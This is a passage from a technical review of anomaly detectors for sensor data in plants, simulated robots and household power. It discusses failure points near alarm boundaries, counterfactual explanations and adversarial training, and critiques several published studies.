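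A signal can pass all these checks and still be false. A thermocouple that reads 3 °C too high might pass, as might an attack that changes several channels together to preserve the relations between them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of clean data satisfies their equations, as does a genuine measurement of a gas sample that someone diluted before it reached the sensor. The equations can also be wrong, in which case an accurate signal fails.

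An independent model can be used to check an alarm, as Perales Gómez and colleagues use support models to check whether an altered anomaly is still an anomaly. But if the second model raises no alarm, it may be unable to respond to that kind of change. In Blakely's tests, a detector based on how fast readings change gave frozen sensors lower anomaly scores than healthy ones, because a healthy sensor always has some noise. Its AUROC was about 0.44, worse than chance, while PCA reconstruction scored 1.00 on the same data. A vote between several detectors that all use rates of change would have got this case wrong.

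Expert reviewers can use information that isn't in the signal. Spacecraft engineers labelled unusual events in years of telemetry for *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024). On one mission, 613 of the 644 events were "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and calibrations. The engineers count a reset as nominal if someone commanded it and as an anomaly if nobody did, so an alarm on identical readings can be false in one case and correct in the other.

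None of the algorithms in the benchmark explicitly distinguishes rare nominal events from anomalies. On the full data from that mission, none could accurately pick out the nine real anomalies in the test period. But expert review is slow, and Kotowski and colleagues describe manual detection as expensive and error-prone. An engineer looking at a plot would also be unlikely to see a change of half the noise level spread over 51 sensors, although a detector could be right to flag it.

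### Nine disturbances that deserve an alarm

Blakely avoids the question of harmless changes, because all nine of his disturbances represent attacks. He derived them from an analysis of how a compromised sensor or controller could make the sodium facility unsafe. The facility has 143 channels, and the chemical process simulator, Tennessee Eastman, has 53. Two of the nine disturbances need equipment that the simulator lacks.

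For each disturbance, he draws the size of the change from the altered channel's own permitted range:

x = ℓ + S · b, with b drawn from Beta(α, β)

where ℓ is the bottom of the range, S is its width, and b is a random fraction between 0 and 1. Depending on α and β, the beta distribution can be a narrow hump, a broad hump or a U shape. The tiers differ in how they set these two numbers. For one simulator channel, whose readings average 55% of the way up the range and have a standard deviation of 5% of it, the four tiers work out as follows:

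| Tier | Shape of the distribution | Standard deviation, as a share of the range | What the attacker is assumed to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | narrow hump around the usual value | 5% | the normal range of the readings |
| 2 | broad hump | 17% | the physics and how the channels are linked |
| 3 | U shape, with most weight near the limits | 37% | the same, but accepts more exposure |
| 4 | U shape over a range twice as wide | 74% | nothing |

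The main runs clip values to the permitted range, so the fourth tier is milder than its definition. Sensor drift also needs a rate of change, drawn from a symmetric, single-peaked distribution whose range widens with each tier.

Values in the first tier have the same spread as in ordinary operation, so an alarm triggered by the size of the reading alone would be a mistake if judged by normal variation, but Blakely counts it as a detection because an attacker made the change. His main results come from the second tier, where the values are often unusual but never leave the permitted range. For the example channel, more than half of them are over two of the channel's usual standard deviations from its mean.

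The table gives the share of altered samples flagged at this tier with a false-alarm budget of 0.1%. Entries are for the best detector in each family, in the order classical / neural / dependency / causal. The classical family includes PCA and T², and the neural family consists of an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster. Dependency detectors flag broken statistical relations between channels, and causal detectors learn which channels influence which.

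| Disturbance | What it does | Real sodium facility | Chemical simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated thermocouple | moves several thermocouples together | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.02 / 1.00 | not possible |
| Flow oscillation | makes flow readings oscillate | 0.06 / 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.34 / 0.84 / 1.00 |
| Operator mimicry | makes small, occasional setpoint changes | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.02 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 / 1.00 |
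| Oscillatory instability | pushes a control loop towards instability | 1.00 / 0.01 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Physics consistent | moves linked channels together | 1.00 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.41 / 1.00 / 0.83 |
| Physics violation | pins sensors at unusual values | 1.00 / 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.00 | not possible |
| Precision trust decay | adds noise and reduces precision | 1.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.79 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
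| Replay | substitutes earlier readings | 0.00 for every family | 0.00 for every family |
| Sensor drift | combines slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

On both processes, at least one classical detector flagged nearly every altered sample for most disturbances. The neural detectors did much worse on the real facility than on the simulator. No detector detected the replay, whose readings are all genuine. The oscillating flow was easy to detect on the simulator but almost undetectable on the real facility.

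These rates count samples, so an operator may still notice an attack when the rate is low. A detector that flags 12% of altered samples raises alarms at 120 times the rate its false-alarm budget allows on normal data. The families are also uneven in size, with four detectors in the classical family and two in each of the others, because Blakely excluded the causal detector PCMCI+. Six entries, all neural or causal, change by more than 0.06 if one of the five random seeds is left out.

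Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other. But at the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs changed order between the two, and Blakely doesn't claim that the association is statistically significant. About 96% of the segments from the real facility were recorded during steady operation, so the results are weak evidence about start-ups or shutdowns, where he expects the neural detectors to do better.

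Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against any detector, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors by crossing distance. A detector that catches every sample of a broad drift may still have a very short crossing distance in a direction that none of the nine disturbances takes. He also wrote the changes into recorded data, so the controllers never reacted to the false readings.

### Slow drift in simulated robots

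In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a controller reacts to the altered readings. Hong trained software agents to control four simulated robots. For each robot, a neural network learned to predict the next observation, and a detector raised an alarm when the squared prediction error became unusual. Each detector tracked the error's smoothed average, variance or percentile.

Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After step 300, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings and increased it by ε at every step. Hong tested 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector setting and ε. As ε increased, the share of runs with an alarm rose steeply from near 0% to near 100%. Hong uses the value of ε where this rise occurs as the detection threshold, ε*.

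| Robot | Usual prediction error | Detection threshold ε* | Offset after 700 steps at ε* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | runs usually end earlier |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

The ranges come from varying the detector's settings. Because ε is a rate of drift, the last column is closer to a crossing distance. It gives the largest offset the readings could have reached by the end of a run at the threshold.

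Accurate predictions did not guarantee early detection. Hopper had the smallest prediction error but the highest threshold. Larger prediction networks reduced the error but hardly changed the thresholds, because the main detector measures errors relative to their usual spread.

False alarms make two of the thresholds less certain. On Walker2d, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs even at the smallest drift. Hong corrected for this with (rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). After the correction, all the settings gave a threshold of about 0.002. For Ant, the lowest threshold is the smallest drift that Hong tested, which the study also uses as its "no drift" baseline, so the real threshold could be lower.

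No detector detected drift that followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, even at the largest ε. Hong argues that the positive and negative offsets cancel out, leaving no trace of the drift in the prediction error. This is doubtful, because squared errors can't cancel. Part of the reason may be that the sine wave was much smaller than the linear drift. At ε = 0.01, the sine wave never moves the readings by more than 0.01, while the linear drift moves them by 7 over 700 steps.

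Size can't easily explain everything, though. On HalfCheetah, the most sensitive detectors caught linear drifts that reached at most 0.2, while the largest sine wave reached 0.5. A test with a constant offset of 0.5 would help separate the explanations. Hong also concludes that detectors based on prediction error miss any symmetrical oscillation. That seems too broad, since one of the two neural detectors in Blakely's study flagged 34% of samples with an oscillating flow on the simulator.

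An alarm on altered readings can be correct even if the machine is healthy when it sounds, because acting on those readings can cause a failure. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, the drift affected only the readings at first, but the robot fell because its controller acted on them. It often fell before any alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. Only much faster drifts set off an alarm first. Hopper is a fragile example, however, as it falls in about half of runs even with almost no drift.

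### Later alarms in exchange for fewer false ones

If no change smaller than d can set off the alarm, a fault that moves the readings by r per day will go unnoticed for at least d/r days. Requiring a larger change in every direction to set off the alarm therefore delays the detection of every slow fault.

The two sensors with a correlation of 0.9 show how large the delay can be. Suppose both readings start at their averages and one sensor then drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a day. The Mahalanobis detector, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, raises an alarm after about 13 days. A detector that ignores the correlation needs a radius of about 3.6 for the same rate, so it takes about 36 days. Its shortest crossing distance is also 3.6, nearly four times the Mahalanobis detector's 0.96. It would therefore rank first for robustness, although it is much slower to detect a failing sensor.

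*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) describes the extreme case of an estimator that gives no weight to its measurements. An attacker can't change its estimates by altering the measurements, but the estimator also gets no information from them. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (2024) finds a milder version of this conflict, in which an estimator must react slowly to suppress measurement noise but quickly to track a fault.

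Training a model to resist small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested image classifiers that were proven to keep the same answer when an image changed by less than a set amount. They found changes within that limit that led people to put the image in a different class. The classifiers kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

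A better aim is a long crossing distance for harmless changes and a short one for harmful changes. A detector that measures changes relative to normal variation already does some of this. However, *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) points out that such a detector has more difficulty detecting faults that move the readings in directions that normally vary a lot.

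Engineers can also design a detector for particular faults. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a method that limits the false-alarm rate and then makes the score as sensitive to faults as possible. The result depends on how one combines the sensitivities to different faults. Suppose one design has sensitivities of 3 and 0.1 to two faults, and another has 2 and 2. An engineer who maximises the sum of squares would choose the first design (9.01 against 8), although it barely responds to the second fault, while one who maximises the product would choose the second (4 against 0.3).

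Neither measure accounts for which faults are dangerous, so Feng and colleagues add a requirement to detect a known critical fault. In tests on a simulated three-tank system and a real battery cell, they found a substantial conflict between detecting that fault and detecting unknown ones.

No such design can distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one when both produce the same readings. For example, recalibrating a thermometer can shift its readings by the same amount as a fault. To respond only to the fault, the detector would need other information, such as the maintenance log.

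## What do the failure points show about a detector, and can they improve it?

A failure point is an altered version of a healthy window that just sets off the alarm. Subtracting the healthy window from it shows how much each reading changed. An engineer can compare these changes across many healthy windows to look for patterns, such as the same two sensors changing repeatedly or one type of operation always needing only a small change to set off the alarm.

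### Reading a set of failure points

The numbers in the following table are invented. It lists, in standardised units, the smallest changes that an L2 search found for five healthy windows from a plant with three sensors. Each window is a single time step. The last column gives the square root of the threshold minus the square root of the score. For a squared-error detector, this difference is easier to compare with a distance than the plain margin.

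| Window | Operation | Flow | Pressure | Temperature | L2 length | Square-root margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | steady | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | steady | −0.28 | +0.32 | +0.02 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| C | steady | +0.35 | −0.31 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| D | start-up | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| E | high load | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

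In windows A to D, almost all of the change is in flow and pressure, which move by similar amounts in opposite directions. The detector probably treats a gap between them as abnormal, as the pump's detector does. Window B fits this pattern if its pressure was higher than its flow to begin with.

Averaging the changes would hide this. The mean change is +0.10 for flow, −0.07 for pressure and +0.18 for temperature, so window E alone would make temperature look like the most important sensor. Comparing the directions of the changes, ignoring overall sign, works better. The absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two changes is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is at least 0.96 for every pair among A to D, and below 0.2 for every pair that includes E.

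Window D needs the smallest change to set off an alarm, but its score was already proportionally close to the threshold, so the detector is no more sensitive to the gap during start-up than during steady operation. If the training data contained few start-ups, adding more might lower such scores, but one window is too little evidence for that. The engineer would need many windows from each type of operation, and should compare the shortest distances in each group as well as the medians.

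Window E has a slightly smaller margin than A, yet the search had to move it more than twice as far to set off the alarm. The detector may respond less to the gap at high load, or the search may have missed a smaller change that would have worked. Applying A's change to E and scaling it up until the alarm sounds would show which. If the alarm sounds at a distance of about 0.40, the temperature result only reflects a failed search. The same check works on a whole collection by trying every direction on every window and keeping the shortest change that sets off the alarm for each window.

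Temperature may still matter in windows A to D, because a slightly larger change in temperature might also set off the alarm. The table doesn't show how likely any of these changes is in the plant. The list of sensors also depends on how size is measured. A signed-gradient search under L∞ could make temperature appear as involved as flow, while a search under L0 might change only one sensor.

For longer windows, the engineer can add up the squared changes for each sensor and for each time step. *ARTA* warns that a detector's score can depend heavily on where in the window a disturbance falls. If the largest changes always fall near the edge, the engineer can move the window by a few steps and search again. A pattern that stays at the edge comes from how the detector divides the record into windows, while one that moves with the signal is more likely to come from the plant.

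These checks are worthwhile even for an accurate detector. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) reviews methods that score how much each input contributed to an alarm, and describes image detectors that found defects well but relied on accidental correlations in the data. A relevance score shows which inputs matter, while a failure point also shows the direction and size of a change that would alter the decision.

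### Do different detectors fail at the same points?

Two detectors can have the same false-alarm rate but very different failure points, as the Mahalanobis detector and the one that ignores correlations do. One way to compare detectors is to scale up each change found on the first until the second responds, then record the ratio of the two sizes. A ratio close to 1 for most windows would suggest that the detectors are sensitive to similar changes.

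The experimental evidence is indirect. In the aircraft study by Luo and colleagues, changes computed on one detector also lowered the accuracy of three others, which suggests that all four were sensitive to changes in some of the same directions. But each change was allowed up to a fixed size, which could take it well past the decision boundary, so the detectors' nearest failure points may still have differed.

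If several different kinds of detector fail at the same point, the cause is more likely to be a real pattern in the data than a quirk of one model. The pattern can still be harmless. For example, if the operators usually run two pumps together, every detector trained on the same record will learn that habit.

### Searching from the anomaly back to normal

Counterfactual explanations of anomalies use the same optimisation in the opposite direction. The search starts from a window that raised an alarm and looks for a similar one that the detector would accept. Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, give a common form of the problem:

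minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original window, x′ is the altered one, f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The weight λ balances reaching the desired output against staying close to the original. If x is anomalous, setting y′ to a normal score gives a counterfactual. If x is healthy, setting y′ to an alarm score would make this a search for false alarms, much like the Carlini–Wagner attack.

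Sulem and colleagues note, however, that adversarial examples often have few constraints, whereas a counterfactual must be plausible to be useful as an explanation. If a patient's blood glucose record raises an alarm, a helpful counterfactual shows values that a healthier patient could have. Plausibility can conflict with making the smallest change. The smallest change to a large spike may leave a spike just below the threshold, which still doesn't look normal.

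The two searches also reach different parts of the boundary. Suppose the two correlated sensors both read 4.0, which raises an alarm. The nearest point that the Mahalanobis detector accepts is (2.96, 2.96), so the counterfactual lowers both readings by 1.04. A search from the centre instead raises one reading by 0.68 and lowers the other by the same amount. An engineer explaining a fault needs the part of the boundary nearest the fault, while one worried about false alarms needs the part nearest healthy operation.

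A counterfactual for a window with many sensors can be hard to read because the change is spread over all of them. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* restricts the change to sensors that the detector reconstructs badly. The method selects a sensor if its error is above 0.75 times the window's 90th-percentile error for more than 90% of the window. It then uses gradient descent to minimise the anomaly score plus a penalty on the size of the change, with the gradients of unselected sensors set to zero.

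The experiments used a water-circulation rig with eight signals and a truck with eleven. The paper reports that its explanations are useful and involve fewer signals than conventional counterfactuals. But the water rig's detector flagged 24% of normal test windows and caught 72% of anomalous ones. There were 6,550 normal and 3,876 anomalous windows, so about 36% of the detector's alarms were false. A counterfactual for one of these false alarms explains why the detector raised it, but there is no fault to diagnose.

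Reconstruction errors may also point to the wrong sensor. If a pump's flow and pressure should both read 1.0 and a fault raises flow to 3.0, the detector reconstructs both as 2.0, so each sensor has an error of 1.0. The selection rule can't be used to identify flow as the only wrong reading. Lowering flow, raising pressure or doing some of both would bring the window back to normal.

Sulem and colleagues produce several different counterfactuals for each anomaly. They argue that any single one is a partial explanation, because several altered windows may be equally good and the best may depend on what the user can change. One version of their gradient-based method changes the series through a predefined type of disturbance, while another doesn't require choosing a type. They plot all the counterfactuals together, coloured by anomaly score, to show how far the signal can move and how the score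 changes.

A set of failure points for one healthy window would be useful for the same reason.

### What the nearest point leaves out

The nearest failure point describes the detector's boundary only near that point. For the two correlated sensors, finding the crossing at a distance of 0.96 doesn't reveal the one at 4.18, where both readings rise together. The nearest point also isn't unique, since (−0.68, +0.68) is as near as (+0.68, −0.68).

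An engineer can explore further by searching again for the shortest change perpendicular to the one already found. For the two sensors, this second search finds the crossing at 4.18. With hundreds of readings, the engineer could repeat the search for the first few directions, then test changes that matter in the plant, such as a bias in each sensor or a delay in each group of sensors.

Testing with random changes can miss the changes a detector is insensitive to. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) found that a detector can flag most random sensor corruption and still be insensitive to particular combinations of changes. We therefore can't infer the crossing distances in some directions from short distances in others. A detector may need both fewer alarms in its most sensitive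 directions and more in its least sensitive ones, and a single robustness score would not reveal this.

Failure points are also unstable because they lie exactly on the boundary, where a little sensor noise can turn the alarm off again. The autoencoder paper mentions earlier work on counterfactuals that keep their new classification when shifted by up to a certain distance. The equivalent for a false alarm is to continue slightly past the boundary and check that the alarm stays on when noise is added.

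### Choosing between detectors

Engineers can use samples near the decision boundary to choose a detector or retrain one. To judge whether this helps, they need to compare detectors' false alarms at thresholds where each catches the same share of real anomalies. Suppose a retrained detector raises half as many false alarms on altered healthy windows, but catches only 70 of 100 recorded faults where the old one caught 80. Raising the old detector's threshold until it also catches 70 might have cut its false alarms just as much. The changes used to test a retrained detector should also differ in kind from those used to train it, since retraining can stop a detector from reacting to one kind of disturbance but not to others.

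*RAMSeS* (Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues, 2026) chooses among existing detectors for each time series. One part of the system searches for a good combination of detectors, and another ranks individual detectors, partly through three tests with artificial data.

The test closest to a search for failure points uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, classifies data as real or artificial. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues insert the generated points with the most ambiguous discriminator scores into the series, lengthening it by up to about 10%. They then measure how well each detector classifies the result.

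These points are near the discriminator's boundary, which may be far from the alarm boundary of every detector in the comparison. The discriminator also supplies the labels, but it learned to separate real data from generated data rather than normal operation from faults.

Another test adds Gaussian noise to single time steps. The size of the noise is 0.95 to 1.05 times the local standard deviation, and points count as anomalies if it is above 1.0 times and as normal otherwise. The two groups are so similar that, with one sensor, even an ideal detector that knew the original reading could label only about 51% of these points correctly. A ranking based on them may therefore be mostly due to chance. The third test inserts random anomalies of varying size.

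The full system's average F1 score was 0.83 on a varied collection of single-signal series, against 0.66 for the best competing method, and 0.89 against 0.80 on server data. On water-pump data it tied with the best competitor at 0.86. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the near-boundary samples contributed.

A separate comparison on six series comes closer to testing whether samples near a boundary are better than random ones for choosing a detector. Detectors chosen with the GAN test had an average F1 of 0.87, and those chosen with random anomalies had 0.88, so the samples near a boundary gave no visible advantage.

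The final evaluation used the benchmarks' own anomalies, so the good results can't come from repeating the artificial tests. But Abdelmaksoud and colleagues report F1 without false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether the chosen detectors raise fewer false alarms at the same detection rate. A more direct method would set every candidate to the same false-alarm rate, discard those that miss too many known faults, and compare the size of the smallest change that sets off each remaining detector.

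### Training against the most influential time steps

*ARTA* changes the detector itself. It trains an LSTM autoencoder together with the network that picks out influential time steps, called the generator. For a healthy window x, the generator produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each time step. The altered window is

x̃ = M · x + (1 − M) · B

where B is each sensor's average over the window. A step with a mask value of 1 keeps its readings, and one with a value of 0 gets the averages instead. The two networks take turns to minimise their own losses:

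generator: −s(x̃) + λ‖M‖₁

detector: s(x) + γ · s(x̃)

The generator learns to raise the score of the altered window, while the detector learns to keep the scores of both windows low. The weight γ controls how much the altered windows count. The term with λ is supposed to limit the generator to changing a few time steps.

As printed, that term instead rewards the generator for altering more steps. In a window of 100 steps, replacing only four leaves 96 mask values at 1, so ‖M‖₁ is 96, while replacing all 100 lowers it to 0. Elsewhere the paper uses high mask values to mark the influential steps, so the two terms in the formula for x̃ are probably swapped.

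The mistake matters for the paper's stability bound. If a further change moves each reading by at most ε, and the mask stays fixed, the paper proves that the score of the masked window changes by at most

L · ε · ‖M‖₁

where L is a Lipschitz constant that also absorbs the number of sensors. *ARTA* interprets this as showing that sparser masks make the score more stable. But the bound counts the steps that the mask keeps. If the generator replaces only four of 100, the bound is 96Lε, barely better than the 100Lε that applies without a mask. The deployed detector uses no mask at all, so the theorem gives it no extra protection, and a squared-error score has a Lipschitz constant only if the readings stay within a fixed range.

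The experiments cover ten datasets, including server measurements, heart recordings and human movement. The main measure is VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and allows some error in the timing of an alarm. *ARTA* had the highest score on seven datasets, although PCA, a much simpler method, tied with it on two of these. *ARTA* came second on the other three.

Removing parts of the method gives these averages over the ten datasets:

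| Version | Mean VUS-PR |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.40 |
| No penalty on the mask | 0.30 |
| Generator that does not adapt to the detector | 0.29 |
| No generator | 0.23 |

The gap between the adaptive and fixed generators suggests that targeting the detector's own weaknesses helps more than training on altered data alone. This is the best evidence among these studies that something like a failure point can improve a detector.

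How well the method works also depends on its weights. When γ was close to zero, the average fell to 0.23, the same as without a generator. When γ was 10,000, it was 0.27, because the detector learned too little about unaltered signals.

The noise tests used different disturbances from those in training. One replaced 1% to 20% of the values with extreme highs or lows, another added noise in which each value partly carries over to the next, and a third added Gaussian noise. On three datasets, *ARTA*'s scores fell more slowly than those of three competing methods. It had learned to tolerate flattened stretches, and it also became less affected by spikes and noise.

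However, VUS-PR can't show whether training reduced false alarms at the same detection rate. Training may also lower the scores of healthy windows. If an engineer then sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, the threshold will be lower too, and the crossing distances may not grow. *ARTA* doesn't report a false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, or test whether a new search finds the boundary farther away.

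*ARTA* describes its masks as similar to real sensor failures such as dropouts. A detector trained to give the masked windows low scores might therefore miss a real failure that an operator would want to know about, such as a frozen data logger.

The masks need to be interpreted as carefully as other failure points. *ARTA* found that they highlight sharp transitions and often cover only part of a labelled anomaly. Replacing a reading with the window's average also changes the signal most where it is far from that average, so some steps may stand out only because the generator altered them more. Weighting the anomaly score by the mask made results worse on eight datasets and left them unchanged on one, but improved them from 0.35 to 0.69 on the human-movement data.

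### Adversarial training on household power data

*Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2025) reports detection and false-alarm rates for detectors that forecast a household's power use from its previous 60 readings. The detectors are meant to catch attacks that use hijacked appliances to add demand to the grid.

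If an attack adds 12 kW, an ordinary forecaster's predictions can soon rise by a similar amount, so the errors shrink and the alarm stops even though the attack continues. When consumption returns to normal, the forecasts may still be too high, so healthy readings set off false alarms.

To prevent this, Madabhushi and Dewri altered 5% of the training examples. They changed only the most recent of the 60 readings, by 4 to 13 kW, and kept the true next reading as the target, so the model learned not to follow a sudden jump. They chose the direction of the change with FGSM, the basic iterative method or PGD, but reversed the sign so that the change reduced the forecast error instead of increasing it. The changes are realistic disturbances within a fixed range of sizes, not the smallest ones that cross the alarm boundary.

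They tested three forecasters: a simple feedforward network (MLP), an LSTM, and convolutional layers combined with an LSTM. The table gives the percentages of attacked readings detected and normal readings flagged on the first of three datasets, for attacks that added a constant amount of power.

| Forecaster | Ordinary training | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
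| MLP | 55.3 / 48.4 | 98.6 / 5.0 | 98.5 / 5.1 | 98.6 / 4.6 |
| LSTM | 51.4 / 44.1 | 95.1 / 12.2 | 45.2 / 18.7 | 55.7 / 38.7 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 96.4 / 5.9 | 96.1 / 5.3 | 96.2 / 5.3 | 96.3 / 5.3 |

The MLP and the LSTM with FGSM both detected more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, so the benefit is clear without matching their detection rates. With the basic iterative method, the LSTM raised fewer false alarms but also detected fewer attacks. The convolutional LSTM's detection rate stayed almost the same, and its false-alarm rate fell by only 0.6 percentage points. On a third dataset, from Norway, the false-alarm rate rose slightly.

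The test attacks were broader than the training changes. They added between 1 and 100 kW to anywhere from 5% to all of the readings, and some grew gradually. Gradual attacks were harder to detect. The MLP trained with PGD caught 81.4% of them on the first dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%.

Choosing the changes with a gradient may not have mattered much for the MLP, since random changes of 4 to 13 kW to the last reading worked about as well. When only one reading is altered, the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. But random changes helped the LSTM less than FGSM did, and they made the convolutional LSTM worse.

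The false-alarm rates may not apply to ordinary operation. The anomaly score is the current forecast error divided by the average of all earlier errors. For the MLP, the threshold is 0.92, the 80th percentile of scores on validation data, so about 20% of ordinary readings should exceed it. But an attack raises the average error, which lowers the scores of later readings. If ordinary errors average 0.3 kW, an error of 0.28 kW sets off the alarm. If an attack has caused errors of 20 kW in half of the earlier readings, it takes an error of more than 9 kW.

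This could explain how the rate fell to 5% with such a low threshold. It may also exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, because a forecaster that doesn't follow an attack makes larger errors during it, which raises the average further. Testing the detectors on a record without attacks would show how many false alarms remain.

The training may bring some healthy windows closer to an alarm. After it, the MLP and LSTM forecasts stayed below 5 kW in tests with added power, and Madabhushi and Dewri warn that genuine surges in consumption could cause false alarms. If a household starts charging an electric car at 7 kW, a forecast below 5 kW is too low by more than 2 kW every minute until the car is full.
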